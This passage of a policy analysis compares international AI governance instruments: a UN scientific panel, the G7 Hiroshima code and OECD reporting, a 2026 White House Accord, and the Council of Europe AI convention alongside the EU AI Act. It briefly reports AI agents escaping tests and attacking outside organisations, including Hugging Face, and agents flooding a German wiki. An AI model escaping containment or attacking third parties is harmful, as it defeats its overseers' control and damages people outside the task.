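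This speed meant less checking. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Guterres supported the brief but encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage further, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The IPCC would have sought such comments before publication. Publishing first is defensible for a warning about a recent accident, but the press release's conclusion that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" was a strong one to draw from an unedited text.

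### Members who work for technology companies

During the negotiations, governments widely agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. But by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. Oweke also notes that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff.

The resolution did not prohibit these appointments. Candidates had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep doing so. But the governments did not require the panel to publish the disclosures, or require members to withdraw from discussions that affect their employers. Morse and colleagues had recommended barring industry and government employees from the expert committee. They would have allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group, because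 companies know things about their systems that outsiders don't.

How much four members can do depends on the decision rule:

- If two-thirds of the 40 could adopt a finding, 27 votes would be enough and it would take 14 to block one.
- If the panel needed unanimity, a single member could block it.

"Broad consensus" could mean almost anything between the two. The members criticised the concentration of AI in a few firms and questioned how companies train agents, so the published texts do not look like the work of a panel captured by industry. A company employee could still have softened a sentence or kept out a finding without readers being able to tell.

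Publishing every member's interests would help, but not every scientific panel does this. Tucker and colleagues note that IPCC authors disclose theirs confidentially to a standing committee. A similar committee with the power to exclude a member from a discussion would address the problem more directly than a public list.

### Bengio's two reports

Bengio's two positions also link the UN panel to the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) records his promise, made as chair in February 2026, to keep supporting such assessments. The panel cites the report repeatedly and takes from it the "evidence dilemma", the difficulty of choosing between acting too early and waiting until it is too late. A government that finds the same warning in both should not treat it as two independent findings. Bengio is also co-president of LawZero,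 an organisation that works on safer AI, so he has a professional interest in how seriously governments take the dangers.

His power at the UN is much smaller, however. The other members elected him, he shares the chair with Ressa, and he cannot overrule the panel, though he can overrule the advisers to his own report. Tucker and colleagues say that the preliminary report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research of some prominent members, but they do not question anyone's integrity. The emphasis could also reflect what the wider panel considered most urgent. The panel has not published a method for choosing topics, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

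In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pouget and colleagues warned of a different risk, that a purely scientist-led assessment under the UN might dilute the material on AI's risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. The UN chose roughly that design. So far there is little sign of dilution, and Bengio's presence may be one reason. The panel's legitimacy is less certain, because although most governments that voted accepted the panel, the United States, home to most of the companies the panel studies, rejected it and also declined to back Bengio's other report.

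## The G7 Hiroshima code and its soft-law models

The United States voted against the UN panel in February 2026, but in 2023 it had helped write the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. The code is soft law, a set of written commitments meant to guide conduct without legal force. No regulator can fine a company for ignoring it, so it has to rely on other kinds of pressure.

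### How soft law can change conduct

When a company publicly promises to test its models for dangerous abilities, journalists, investors and its own staff can hold it to that promise. The promise may have legal consequences, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about what they do. Companies also watch one another, and a developer whose rivals have all signed will have to explain why it hasn't.

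Buyers can add commercial pressure to report. If a ministry or bank buys AI only from suppliers that have published a safety report, reporting becomes effectively mandatory for any company that wants the contract.

Legislators can later turn soft law into binding rules. The EU took its legal definition of an AI system largely from the OECD, and in 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks like the ones companies had promised at the Seoul summit. This is easier than writing new rules from scratch, since governments have already agreed on the wording or companies have done some of the work. But voluntary promises can delay legislation if they persuade lawmakers that companies are already dealing with the problem.

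### From Hiroshima to eleven actions

G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in May 2023 to promote what The National Law Review calls guardrails for advanced AI. By autumn, their officials had produced eleven guiding principles for developers and a code of conduct that adds practical detail to each. G7 leaders (2023) welcomed both texts on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, and promised to review and update them.

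The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* had two recent precedents. In May 2019, 42 governments adopted the OECD AI Principles, which consist of five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. On 21 July 2023, seven American companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The table compares both with the actions in the G7 code.

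| Action in the code | White House commitments, 2023 | OECD AI Principles, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find and reduce risks before and during release | Red-team testing | Risk management throughout a system's life |
| 2. Look for faults and misuse after release | Rewards for outsiders who find faults | Risk management throughout a system's life |
| 3. Publish a system's abilities, limits and suitable uses | Almost the same words | Transparency in general |
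| 4. Share information about risks and incidents | Sharing among companies and governments | None |
| 5. Adopt and publish policies for managing risk | None | Accountability in general |
| 6. Guard against intruders and disloyal staff | The same, to protect unreleased model weights | Security in general |
| 7. Help users recognise AI-made content | The same, for sound and images | People should know when they are dealing with AI |
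| 8. Give priority to research on reducing risks | Research on risks to society | Public investment in research |
| 9. Build AI to address the world's greatest challenges | Almost the same words | AI should benefit people and the planet |
| 10. Develop and adopt international technical standards | None | Governments should promote standards |
| 11. Check training data; protect personal data and intellectual property | Privacy, as a research topic | Privacy |

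All eight White House promises reappear in the code, and some of the wording is too distinctive to be a coincidence. In both texts, developers promise to publish their systems' "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Both also mention "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who find faults, and the danger that models might copy themselves. The American text is three months older, so the G7 must have borrowed from the White House. On the day the leaders announced the code, Mustafa Suleyman's Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code "builds on existing commitments, like those made at the White House in July".

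The drafters described the code as building on the OECD Principles. They took its broad framework from the Principles, including the emphasis on human rights and democratic values and the advice to keep records of a system's datasets, processes and decisions. Most of the specific steps for developers came from Washington.

The G7 code had no signatories, whereas seven named companies had made the White House commitments and said they would keep them until binding rules covered the same issues. Any organisation in the world could endorse the G7 code, but at first nobody had to say publicly whether they were following it.

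### The questionnaire

In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, G7 ministers asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring how organisations applied the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). OECD staff tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

The original version, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections, each linked to numbered actions in the code:

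| Section | Questions | Actions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Managing risks and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| Public reporting on advanced systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Governance and handling of incidents | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Labelling AI-made content | 2 | 7, 10 |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
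| Benefits to people and the world | 4 | 9 |

The only yes-or-no question is whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks. Respondents can write answers of any length to the others.

To take part in HAIP reporting, an organisation must come from a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has signed up to the OECD Principles (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). This rule excludes Chinese developers, as well as companies in some countries that support the process, such as Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Organisations in 13 of the 57 countries in the G7's "Friends Group" are ineligible.

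The OECD publishes each report in full under the organisation's name and lists the organisation under a "HAIP Brand", with its logo. According to the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not assess the substance of the answers. The respondent ticks a box to confirm that the answers are accurate and truthful.

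Under the pilot rules, the OECD could remove an organisation from the HAIP Brand for four reasons:

- It turns out not to come from an eligible country.
- It has not reported for more than a year.
- It does not answer a request for further information in time.
- It gave information it did not believe to be accurate, or acted in a way that was inconsistent with its report.

The last reason looks strict, but the rules do not make anyone responsible for investigating whether a company acts as its report describes.

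### Sixty reports

The OECD published the first 19 reports in the spring of 2025. By late November there were 24, and Infosys, an Indian technology company, filed the 25th on 29 December. On 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency, the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire. OECD (2026) describes it as simpler and more suitable for small companies, with separate questions for those that build models, build applications or use them. The new version also covers AI agents.

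The public list kept by the OECD gives these totals up to 19 November 2026:

- 25 reports in 2025 + 35 in 2026 = 60 reports
- 25 organisations in the first year + 19 newcomers = 44 organisations

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. Meta and xAI are not on the list for either year. Nine of the first 25 organisations, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not published a second report, although more than a year had passed since their first. When the OECD launched the new version, it said that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. By 19 November, only about 20 of the 55 named in its announcement had a report on the list. Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among those without one.

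Companies seem more likely to take part when their own government is promoting the scheme. Japan started the Hiroshima process, and nine of the first 24 reports came from Japanese organisations, while none came from France. After France hosted the relaunch, ten of the 19 newcomers were French, including the operator of the Paris metro. This looks like peer pressure, but it may not last once a country's G7 presidency ends. Brookings noted that the G7 leaders' texts from the Évian summit in June 2026, less than a month after the relaunch, did not mention the Hiroshima process.

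### Three older ways of checking

The OECD has a stricter system for companies, the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which governments adopted in 1976. About 50 governments now apply the guidelines, which cover subjects such as labour, human rights, bribery and the environment. Companies are free to ignore them, but each government has to set up a national contact point, an office that hears complaints.

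A trade union, a campaign group or someone affected by a company's actions can complain to this office. Its staff decide whether the case deserves attention, offer to mediate, and publish a statement about the outcome. Some also state whether the company broke the guidelines. In 2015 Canada withdrew its diplomats' trade support from a mining company, China Gold International Resources, which had refused to take part in a case about a mine in Tibet. Such penalties are rare.

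Companies that join the UN Global Compact, which Kofi Annan launched in 2000, promise to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to report their progress every year. The Compact's office has delisted thousands of companies that stopped reporting. It does not routinely check the reports' contents, so a company with a poor record can stay on the list by submitting a report every year. Critics call this "bluewashing", after the UN's colour.

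The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), one of the models for the proposal to certify countries' AI rules, is the toughest of the three. Its origins are similar to those of the Hiroshima framework. The G7 founded the task force at its 1989 summit in Paris, and the OECD houses its secretariat. To assess a country, members send experts who interview officials and bankers and rate both the country's rules and how well they work. All the members then debate and adopt the report. Countries with serious gaps go on a public "grey list" while they follow an agreed plan to close them. For the worst cases, the task force calls on its members to take countermeasures.

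| System | Who reports or is examined | Who checks | Worst likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Guidelines | Companies that face a complaint | National contact point | Critical statement; sometimes loss of government support |
| UN Global Compact | Participating companies, yearly | Compact's office, mainly for whether a report has arrived | Removal from the list |
| FATF | Countries | Evaluators from other countries | Public listing, wary banks and countermeasures |
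| Hiroshima framework | Organisations that volunteer | OECD staff, for eligibility, completeness and links | Removal from the HAIP Brand |

The Hiroshima framework most closely resembles the Global Compact. Both require a yearly report, keep a public list and remove those who stop reporting. The Hiroshima framework adds a common questionnaire and a check that respondents have answered everything, although the Compact has since introduced a standard questionnaire too. There is little evidence that the framework borrowed from the Compact, since no published document shows that the OECD's staff had it in mind, and a yearly report is an obvious requirement for a voluntary scheme.

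There is better evidence for the OECD Guidelines. The G7 code refers companies to them, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* lists among the texts it follows the organisation's guidance on due diligence for responsible AI, which grew out of the guidelines. So the drafters copied some of the standards but left out the complaints office. Someone who believes a company's Hiroshima report is false has no set procedure for challenging it. They might complain to a national contact point under the guidelines, since most reporting companies come from countries that have one.

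The G7 repeated only the task force's division of labour, in which leaders adopt a standard and staff in Paris run the system. It left out the visits by outside experts, the ratings and the lists of poor performers, which give the task force its influence. G7 governments knew these features well because they had been using them for over thirty years. They could have asked their AI safety institutes to send experts to check one another's companies, but that would have needed the companies' consent or a new law, which may be why they settled for a questionnaire.

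### One question, two answers

Question 4(f) is about whether the organisation shares information about incidents involving its advanced AI, and whether it reports it publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic both published answers on 15 April 2025.

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI says it shares information about incidents "when appropriate". The company says it may contact customers, partners or researchers directly, make legally required disclosures, take part in voluntary initiatives, or publish posts about "incidents with broader impact". It decides how much to disclose by balancing transparency against security and confidentiality.

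Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to the Transparency Hub on the company's website. It also says that Anthropic is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and has signed an agreement there to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. The answer on the form does not directly state whether Anthropic reports incidents to the public.

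Readers can confirm that OpenAI has published posts about misuse of its models and that Anthropic belongs to the forum. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many incidents it chose not to mention or how large an impact must be to count as "broader", and nobody outside the forum can tell what Anthropic shared there. Neither company gave a number of incidents or a deadline for reporting them.

Events in September 2026 tested OpenAI's answer. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company confirmed its part in an incident in which AI agents filled a German wiki. According to Reuters, OpenAI's leaders had known about this for weeks and said nothing. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such information. The EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches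 and serious harm, but the wiki incident didn't clearly fit either category.

It would be hard to show that OpenAI broke its promise to disclose incidents when appropriate, because it could argue that the right time had not yet come. The OECD could in principle delist a company for acting inconsistently with its report, but almost any conduct is consistent with an answer this loose. Answering a question such as "How many days after discovering a serious incident will you report it, and to whom?" would have given readers a promise they could check.

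### Self-description or comparison?

Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports available in late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers high-level and hard to verify. Companies described their red-team tests but rarely gave results, and most did not clearly separate existing practices from planned or trial ones. Critics who see the reports as public relations base much of their case on these weaknesses.

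The study also casts doubt on the framework's main selling point. OECD staff had hoped that common questions would make companies' practices comparable, but the respondents did not describe the same things:

- 13 described practices across the whole company.
- 10 mixed company-wide policies with details of particular models.
- 1 concentrated on particular models.

The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues list Microsoft's at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Anthropic's at 10. A short report isn't necessarily evasive, since Anthropic's hub contains much more than its answers do. But a company can change its website at any time, and readers of the OECD's copy then won't know what the company was claiming in April 2025. The researchers noticed that companies under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail in the form than others did, even though they had the staff to answer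 in detail, and pointed to documents they controlled.

Defenders can reply that a new scheme needs participants before it can become strict. Participating organisations told University of Tokyo researchers that they objected to scoring or ranking the reports, according to a summary of the interviews by Bogen and colleagues. Tighter rules might therefore have driven some of them away. The *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says that participants reported several internal benefits. Bogen and colleagues say these can include finding gaps, settling who is responsible for what, and getting departments to use the same terms. Customers can also use the reports to compare which risks each supplier takes seriously.

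These benefits are modest but plausible. The wiki incident illustrates another use for common questions, which produce a dated answer from each company on the same subject. Even a vague answer from April 2025 shows what a company was willing to promise before it had an incident to explain. This requires the answer to be in the report itself, and Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies copy text into the form instead of linking to it.

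It is much harder to show that the code has changed what companies do. Anthropic lists it on the Transparency Hub as a commitment related to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. But Anthropic first published that policy in September 2023, a month before the G7 announced the code. Binding law may also explain some of the answers. Hersey (2025) pointed out in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Bogen and colleagues surveyed organisations that had submitted reports and asked whether reporting had encouraged changes in their policies, but they do not give a count of the answers.

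The researchers come from two Washington policy organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which filed reports, and one contributor has since joined Amazon's cloud business. These ties do not seem to have softened the findings much, as they are critical of the large companies. The researchers recruited survey participants through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the responses may not represent the wider industry.

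Among other changes, they want companies to state which parts of a report an outside auditor has checked and what the auditor found. They also suggest that governments and large buyers take good reports into account when awarding contracts. A purchasing rule would probably do more than another revision of the questionnaire, because it would give Meta and other absent companies a commercial reason to take part.

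### The White House Accord of 2026

The United States chose voluntary commitments again on 29 September 2026, after AI agents escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations that summer. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

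The accord has two advantages over the Hiroshima framework. Meta and xAI signed it, and the companies agreed to let outsiders check their controls. How useful those checks are will depend on who chooses the auditors and whether they publish their findings. If an auditor reports only to the company's board, the public would have only the company's own description of itself, as with the OECD's questionnaire.

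## The Council of Europe convention and its treaty models

The G7 code is voluntary, but in the same period governments negotiated a binding treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. A framework convention sets general duties and leaves the detail to national law or later protocols. The drafters relied mostly on the Council of Europe's earlier treaties, rather than on the World Trade Organization or the International Civil Aviation Organization, which the literature of 2023 had suggested as models for coordinating regulation.

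Ten governments founded the Council of Europe in 1949 to protect human rights and democracy. It now has 46 members, including Britain, Norway, Turkey and Ukraine, and it expelled Russia in 2022. People often confuse it with the European Union, whose 27 members all also belong to the Council. The EU can pass laws that apply directly in its member countries, while the Council of Europe can only offer treaties, which bind only the governments that ratify them.

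Some of these treaties are also open to countries outside Europe. The United States ratified the Council's cybercrime convention in 2006, and Uruguay joined its data protection convention in 2013.

Work on the AI treaty began before ChatGPT appeared, so the 2023 calls for new global agencies can't have prompted it. A Council of Europe committee proposed possible elements of a treaty in December 2021. Member governments then ordered a text based on the organisation's own "standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The talks took two years and included the EU and 11 non-member states, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The 11 included Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States. Sixty-eight representatives of industry and civil society took part as observers.

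The governments adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The drafters had taken account of the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration, but their main concerns were older ones, such as discrimination, surveillance and unfair decisions by officials.

### Five older treaties

The governments' instruction shows that they meant to borrow from earlier treaties, but it doesn't specify which ones. The convention's preamble (Council of Europe, 2024) mentions two of the five most likely models, the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 and the 1981 data protection treaty known as Convention 108. The other three appear only in the explanatory report published with the convention (Council of Europe, 2024). We have to compare the wording of the treaties to see how much the drafters took from each.

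The AI convention requires governments to ensure that the use of AI respects rights they have already accepted, rather than listing new ones. Many of those rights come from the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects privacy, fair trials and free expression, among others. The AI convention's article on remedies uses terms found in the European convention, but also in a UN covenant and the American Convention on Human Rights, because the European convention does not bind countries such as Japan. Under the European convention, people can take a government to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg if national courts fail them. The AI convention has no equivalent court, so individuals cannot sue under it before an international judge, and governments settle disputes about it by negotiation or other peaceful means.

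Convention 108 gave the AI convention its concern with personal data and probably a way of adjusting its scope. It lets governments declare, when they sign or ratify, that they will exclude certain kinds of data files, and the AI convention uses a similar declaration for private companies. Convention 108 also allows governments to grant people "a wider measure of protection" than it requires. Almost the same sentence appears in the AI convention and in the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine (1997), so the drafters could have taken it from either earlier treaty.

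The drafters also seem to have drawn on the Oviedo Convention, which calls on governments to ensure public discussion of the fundamental questions raised by biology and medicine, in light of their social, economic, ethical and legal implications. Article 19 of the AI convention calls for public discussion of important questions about AI and lists the same four kinds of implication. Few treaties call for public debate, so this similarity is good evidence of copying, even though the AI convention's explanatory report mentions the Oviedo Convention only in a list. Both treaties also begin their principles with human dignity, but this is weaker evidence because the explanatory report traces the idea to general human rights texts such as the Universal Declaration.

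Governments later supplemented the Oviedo Convention with protocols on subjects such as cloning and organ transplants. The AI convention's preamble similarly allows for "further instruments".

The Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities (1995), an earlier Council of Europe treaty, sets objectives and lets each government decide how to meet them, as the AI convention does. But the UN climate treaty of 1992 had already made the term "framework convention" familiar, and the AI convention's explanatory report cites the minorities treaty only as a source of rules against discrimination. The minorities treaty also has a committee of independent experts that examines each government's reports, usually visits the country, and writes an opinion. The AI convention has no such committee, and governments report only to one another.

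The AI convention borrows most clearly from the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001), which requires governments to outlaw offences such as hacking and help each other collect electronic evidence. The United States, Canada and Japan helped to draft the Budapest Convention, and about 80 countries have joined. It includes a clause for federal countries, whose central governments may lack the power to carry out every duty. The AI convention repeats this clause almost word for word. A federal government may limit its obligations to fit its constitution, but must then send the remaining provisions to its states with a "favourable opinion". The AI convention's explanatory report cites the Budapest clause as a precedent. The link between the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and CERN rests on the same kind of evidence, a distinctive passage with a named source.

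Some other similarities between the Budapest and AI conventions are weaker evidence that one shaped the other. Both need five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council members. But the drafters based most of the AI treaty's closing articles on a standard set that the Council adopted in 2017, so the shared requirement shows only that they followed the organisation's usual practice.

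### What governments have to do

The convention covers an AI system from its design to its retirement, if it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters took their definition of an AI system from the OECD. These are a government's main duties:

| Part of the treaty | What a government must do |
|---|---|
| Principles | Take measures on dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability |
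| Remedies | Have important systems documented, give affected people enough information to contest a decision, and let them complain |
| Risk management | Have risks identified, monitored and reduced; require testing before first use where appropriate; consider whether to ban some uses |
| Oversight | Give one or more independent bodies the powers and resources to check compliance |
| Reporting | Report to the other parties within two years of joining, then periodically |

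Most of these duties are loosely worded. Governments must "adopt or maintain" measures, so an existing law may be enough. On reliability, they need only take measures "as appropriate", which "could include" requirements on quality and security. It would be hard to show that a government had broken that article unless it had done very little.

The governments that join will meet as a conference of the parties. The Council's secretary general calls a meeting when one is needed, or when a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers asks for one. The conference can discuss problems, help settle disputes and recommend how to interpret the treaty, but its recommendations are not binding, and it cannot inspect companies or fine governments. It can propose amendments, which take effect only after every party has accepted them.

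The treaty also excludes research and development on systems that nobody has yet made available for use. The governments at Bletchley worried about what companies might discover while training and testing new models, and much of that work falls outside the treaty. The exclusion does not apply to tests that could themselves interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could argue that this exception covers a case like July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, although the drafters wrote it before any such incident. The argument would work only if the attack threatened something like people's privacy.

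### Private companies and national security

Governments that join must apply the treaty in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, they can either apply the treaty's principles and duties directly or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. The Council of Europe's explanatory report says these measures can be voluntary. Each government must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later. The drafters expected governments that chose the looser option to develop their approach over time.

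The explanatory report doesn't say who asked for this choice. Press reports during the talks attributed it mainly to the United States, with support from Britain, Canada and some other countries outside the EU, while the European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies. The question was still open in December 2023, when the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft in which every provision was provisional, with one round of talks left.

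In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova, a law professor at Lund University, argues that the Council's character affected how the treaty covers public and private uses of AI. Human rights treaties place duties on states, which then have to protect people from companies through their own laws. This explains why the drafters treated public and private uses differently, but they didn't have to make the difference so large. The Council's Convention 108, written in 1981, applied to both sectors alike, and the AI negotiators did not follow that precedent on their most contested question.

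The treaty has two separate security exemptions. It excludes national defence altogether, in a sentence the drafters took from the Council's founding statute of 1949. Governments also don't have to apply the treaty when they use AI to protect national security, although they must still respect international law and their own democratic institutions. Ordinary police work remains covered unless national security is at stake. If a system has both security and civilian uses, the treaty covers the civilian ones. The treaty creates no international body to review a government's claim that national security is involved.

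European governments, as well as the United States, had good reason to want this second exemption, whoever asked for it first. The EU's own AI law excludes systems used exclusively for national security, and EU treaties leave the subject to each member country. When EU governments approved the convention in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), they also told the Commission not to discuss national security at the conference of the parties.

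### A refused benefit

Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit. A private contractor runs an AI system that scores applications for the benefits office, and an official follows its recommendation and rejects hers. She could live in country A or country B, both of which have joined the treaty. Country A applies it fully to private companies, while country B has chosen "other appropriate measures".

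1. **Is the system covered?** The contractor acts on behalf of a public authority, so both countries must apply the treaty to it. The system must count as AI, however, and a program that only follows rules written by people does not. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, used simple income averaging and would probably have fallen outside the definition.
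2. **Did it matter enough?** Each government judges whether a system significantly affects human rights, and whether it "substantially informed" a decision. Both seem clear here, because the official relied on the score and the woman may lose her home.
3. **What can she find out?** She should get enough information to contest the refusal.
4. **Who can change the decision?** She must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. The explanatory report gives review by a human as an example of a suitable safeguard.

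So far she has the same protection in both countries. That changes if the contractor built its system on a model from another company that also sells it to banks and landlords and never checked whether it marks down single mothers. Country A must apply the treaty's risk management rules to that developer, while Country B must address the danger but could rely on a voluntary industry code. The woman might then win her appeal without anyone correcting the model, and the next applicant could have the same problem. Country B's benefits office could prevent this by refusing to buy a system without evidence of testing.

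The choice matters much more if a private bank uses the model to refuse her a loan. In country A, she should have the same rights to get information and to complain as she had against the benefits office. Country B could rely on a voluntary code to govern the bank.

### The EU AI Act and product safety

The EU's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, follows EU product-safety law. Since the 1980s, that law has set essential requirements for goods such as toys and lifts and left the technical detail to standards organisations. The manufacturer checks that its product meets the requirements, sometimes with an outside examiner, and puts a "CE" mark on it. National authorities can order unsafe goods off the market.

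The AI Act applies this system to "high-risk" AI, including systems that help decide who gets essential public benefits. Once those rules take effect, the developer in the housing case will have to manage risks, check its data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible before selling the system. The Council of the European Union's decision describes the act as harmonised rules on placing AI systems on the market and using them. It cites the EU's power to regulate its single market as a legal basis. In a 2025 memorandum reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission called the act "the first comprehensive regulation on artificial intelligence".

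Product testing is not ideal for protecting rights. A faulty lift endangers everyone who uses it, but a benefits system can be accurate on average and still treat one family unjustly. EU legislators therefore added some protections that product law usually lacks, including a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The convention starts from the person who has been harmed, which suits such cases better, but it leaves almost everything else to national law.

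| Question | Council of Europe convention | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Human rights treaties | Product-safety law |
| Who has the duties? | Governments | Mainly developers, sellers and users of AI |
| Who checks? | National oversight bodies; governments report to one another | National authorities; the AI Office for general-purpose models |
| Strongest international or EU-level measure | Recommendation by the conference | Order to withdraw a model; fines |
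| Specific rules for the most capable models | None | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reporting |

The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself, if necessary with access to the code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be:

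- €20 billion × 0.03 = €600 million

The conference of the parties will have no comparable power over companies or governments. The AI Office is the closest governments came in these years to building the enforcement body many people asked for in 2023, but it works only within the EU and under EU law, not under a treaty with the United States or China.

### Twenty signatures, one ratification

By June 2026, 19 countries and the EU had signed the convention, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Fourteen of the countries belong to the Council of Europe, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Canada and Japan signed during the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, according to an announcement by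 Alain Berset, the Council's secretary general.

Only the EU had ratified. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, and the EU deposited its ratification in Chișinău on 15 May, the Council of Europe (2026) reported. The treaty was not yet in force. It still needed:

- 5 ratifications − 1 = 4 more
- at least 3 of those 4 from members of the Council of Europe, which the EU itself is not

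EU countries have left ratification to the Union, so for now the three ratifications required from Council of Europe members will have to come from the 19 members outside the EU, 14 of which have signed. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. If that ratification came on 10 December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

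This is slow, but not unusually so. The Budapest Convention, which needed the same number of ratifications, took more than two and a half years to enter into force, and Convention 108 took more than four.

Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the treaty's chapters to private companies, the EU through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" instead. The database listed no declaration from the United States, Britain, Canada or Japan, which don't have to make one until they ratify.

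The conference will also have to settle how many votes the EU gets. The EU wants 27, one for each of its members. With the smallest possible number of parties, this would give it:

- 27 ÷ (27 + 4) = 87 per cent of the votes

Even if all 19 countries that had signed by June ratified, the EU would have 27 of 46 votes, or 59 per cent. The parties must agree on the rules by consensus, so a single country could block them. The Council of the European Union's fallback is to let EU members join individually alongside the Union. That would avoid a special voting rule but could give the European bloc more votes.

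### Does the treaty add anything?

Critics can find support for their main charge in the explanatory report, which states that no provision is meant to create new human rights or human rights obligations. European courts could already stop abusive systems without an AI treaty. In 2020 a Dutch court ended the use of SyRI, a program that searched government data for signs of benefit fraud, because it violated the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights. The EU has also decided to carry out the convention exclusively through the AI Act and its other existing laws, so ratification gives people there very little new.

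People can't easily use a right if they don't know that a machine helped make a decision, or why it did. The treaty's duties to document important systems and give people enough information to contest a decision are therefore useful additions, and the explanatory report calls the duties on remedies "new obligations". Ratification also makes it a little harder for the EU to abandon its AI law, because the EU would need another way to meet its treaty duties, though it could leave the treaty with about three months' notice.

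Defenders can reply that the treaty matters most outside Europe. Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States have accepted broad human rights duties under UN treaties, but their residents cannot take complaints to the Strasbourg court. The convention would give their governments common duties on AI and require them to report on what they had done. Such countries could realistically join, as countries outside Europe have joined the Budapest Convention.

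This reply describes something that could happen but has not yet. None of the five non-European signatories had ratified the treaty by June 2026, and six of the 11 outside countries that helped negotiate it had not signed, including Australia and Mexico. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but its successor has since voted against the UN's scientific panel and resisted foreign rules on AI, so American ratification looks unlikely.

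If the United States ratified, it could choose the looser option for its companies and exclude national security. Most research on unreleased models would fall outside the treaty regardless. The convention would then do little to constrain frontier AI in the country that develops most of it. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only after the treaty enters into force, by invitation and with the consent of every existing party.

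## United States–China talks and Cold War confidence-building

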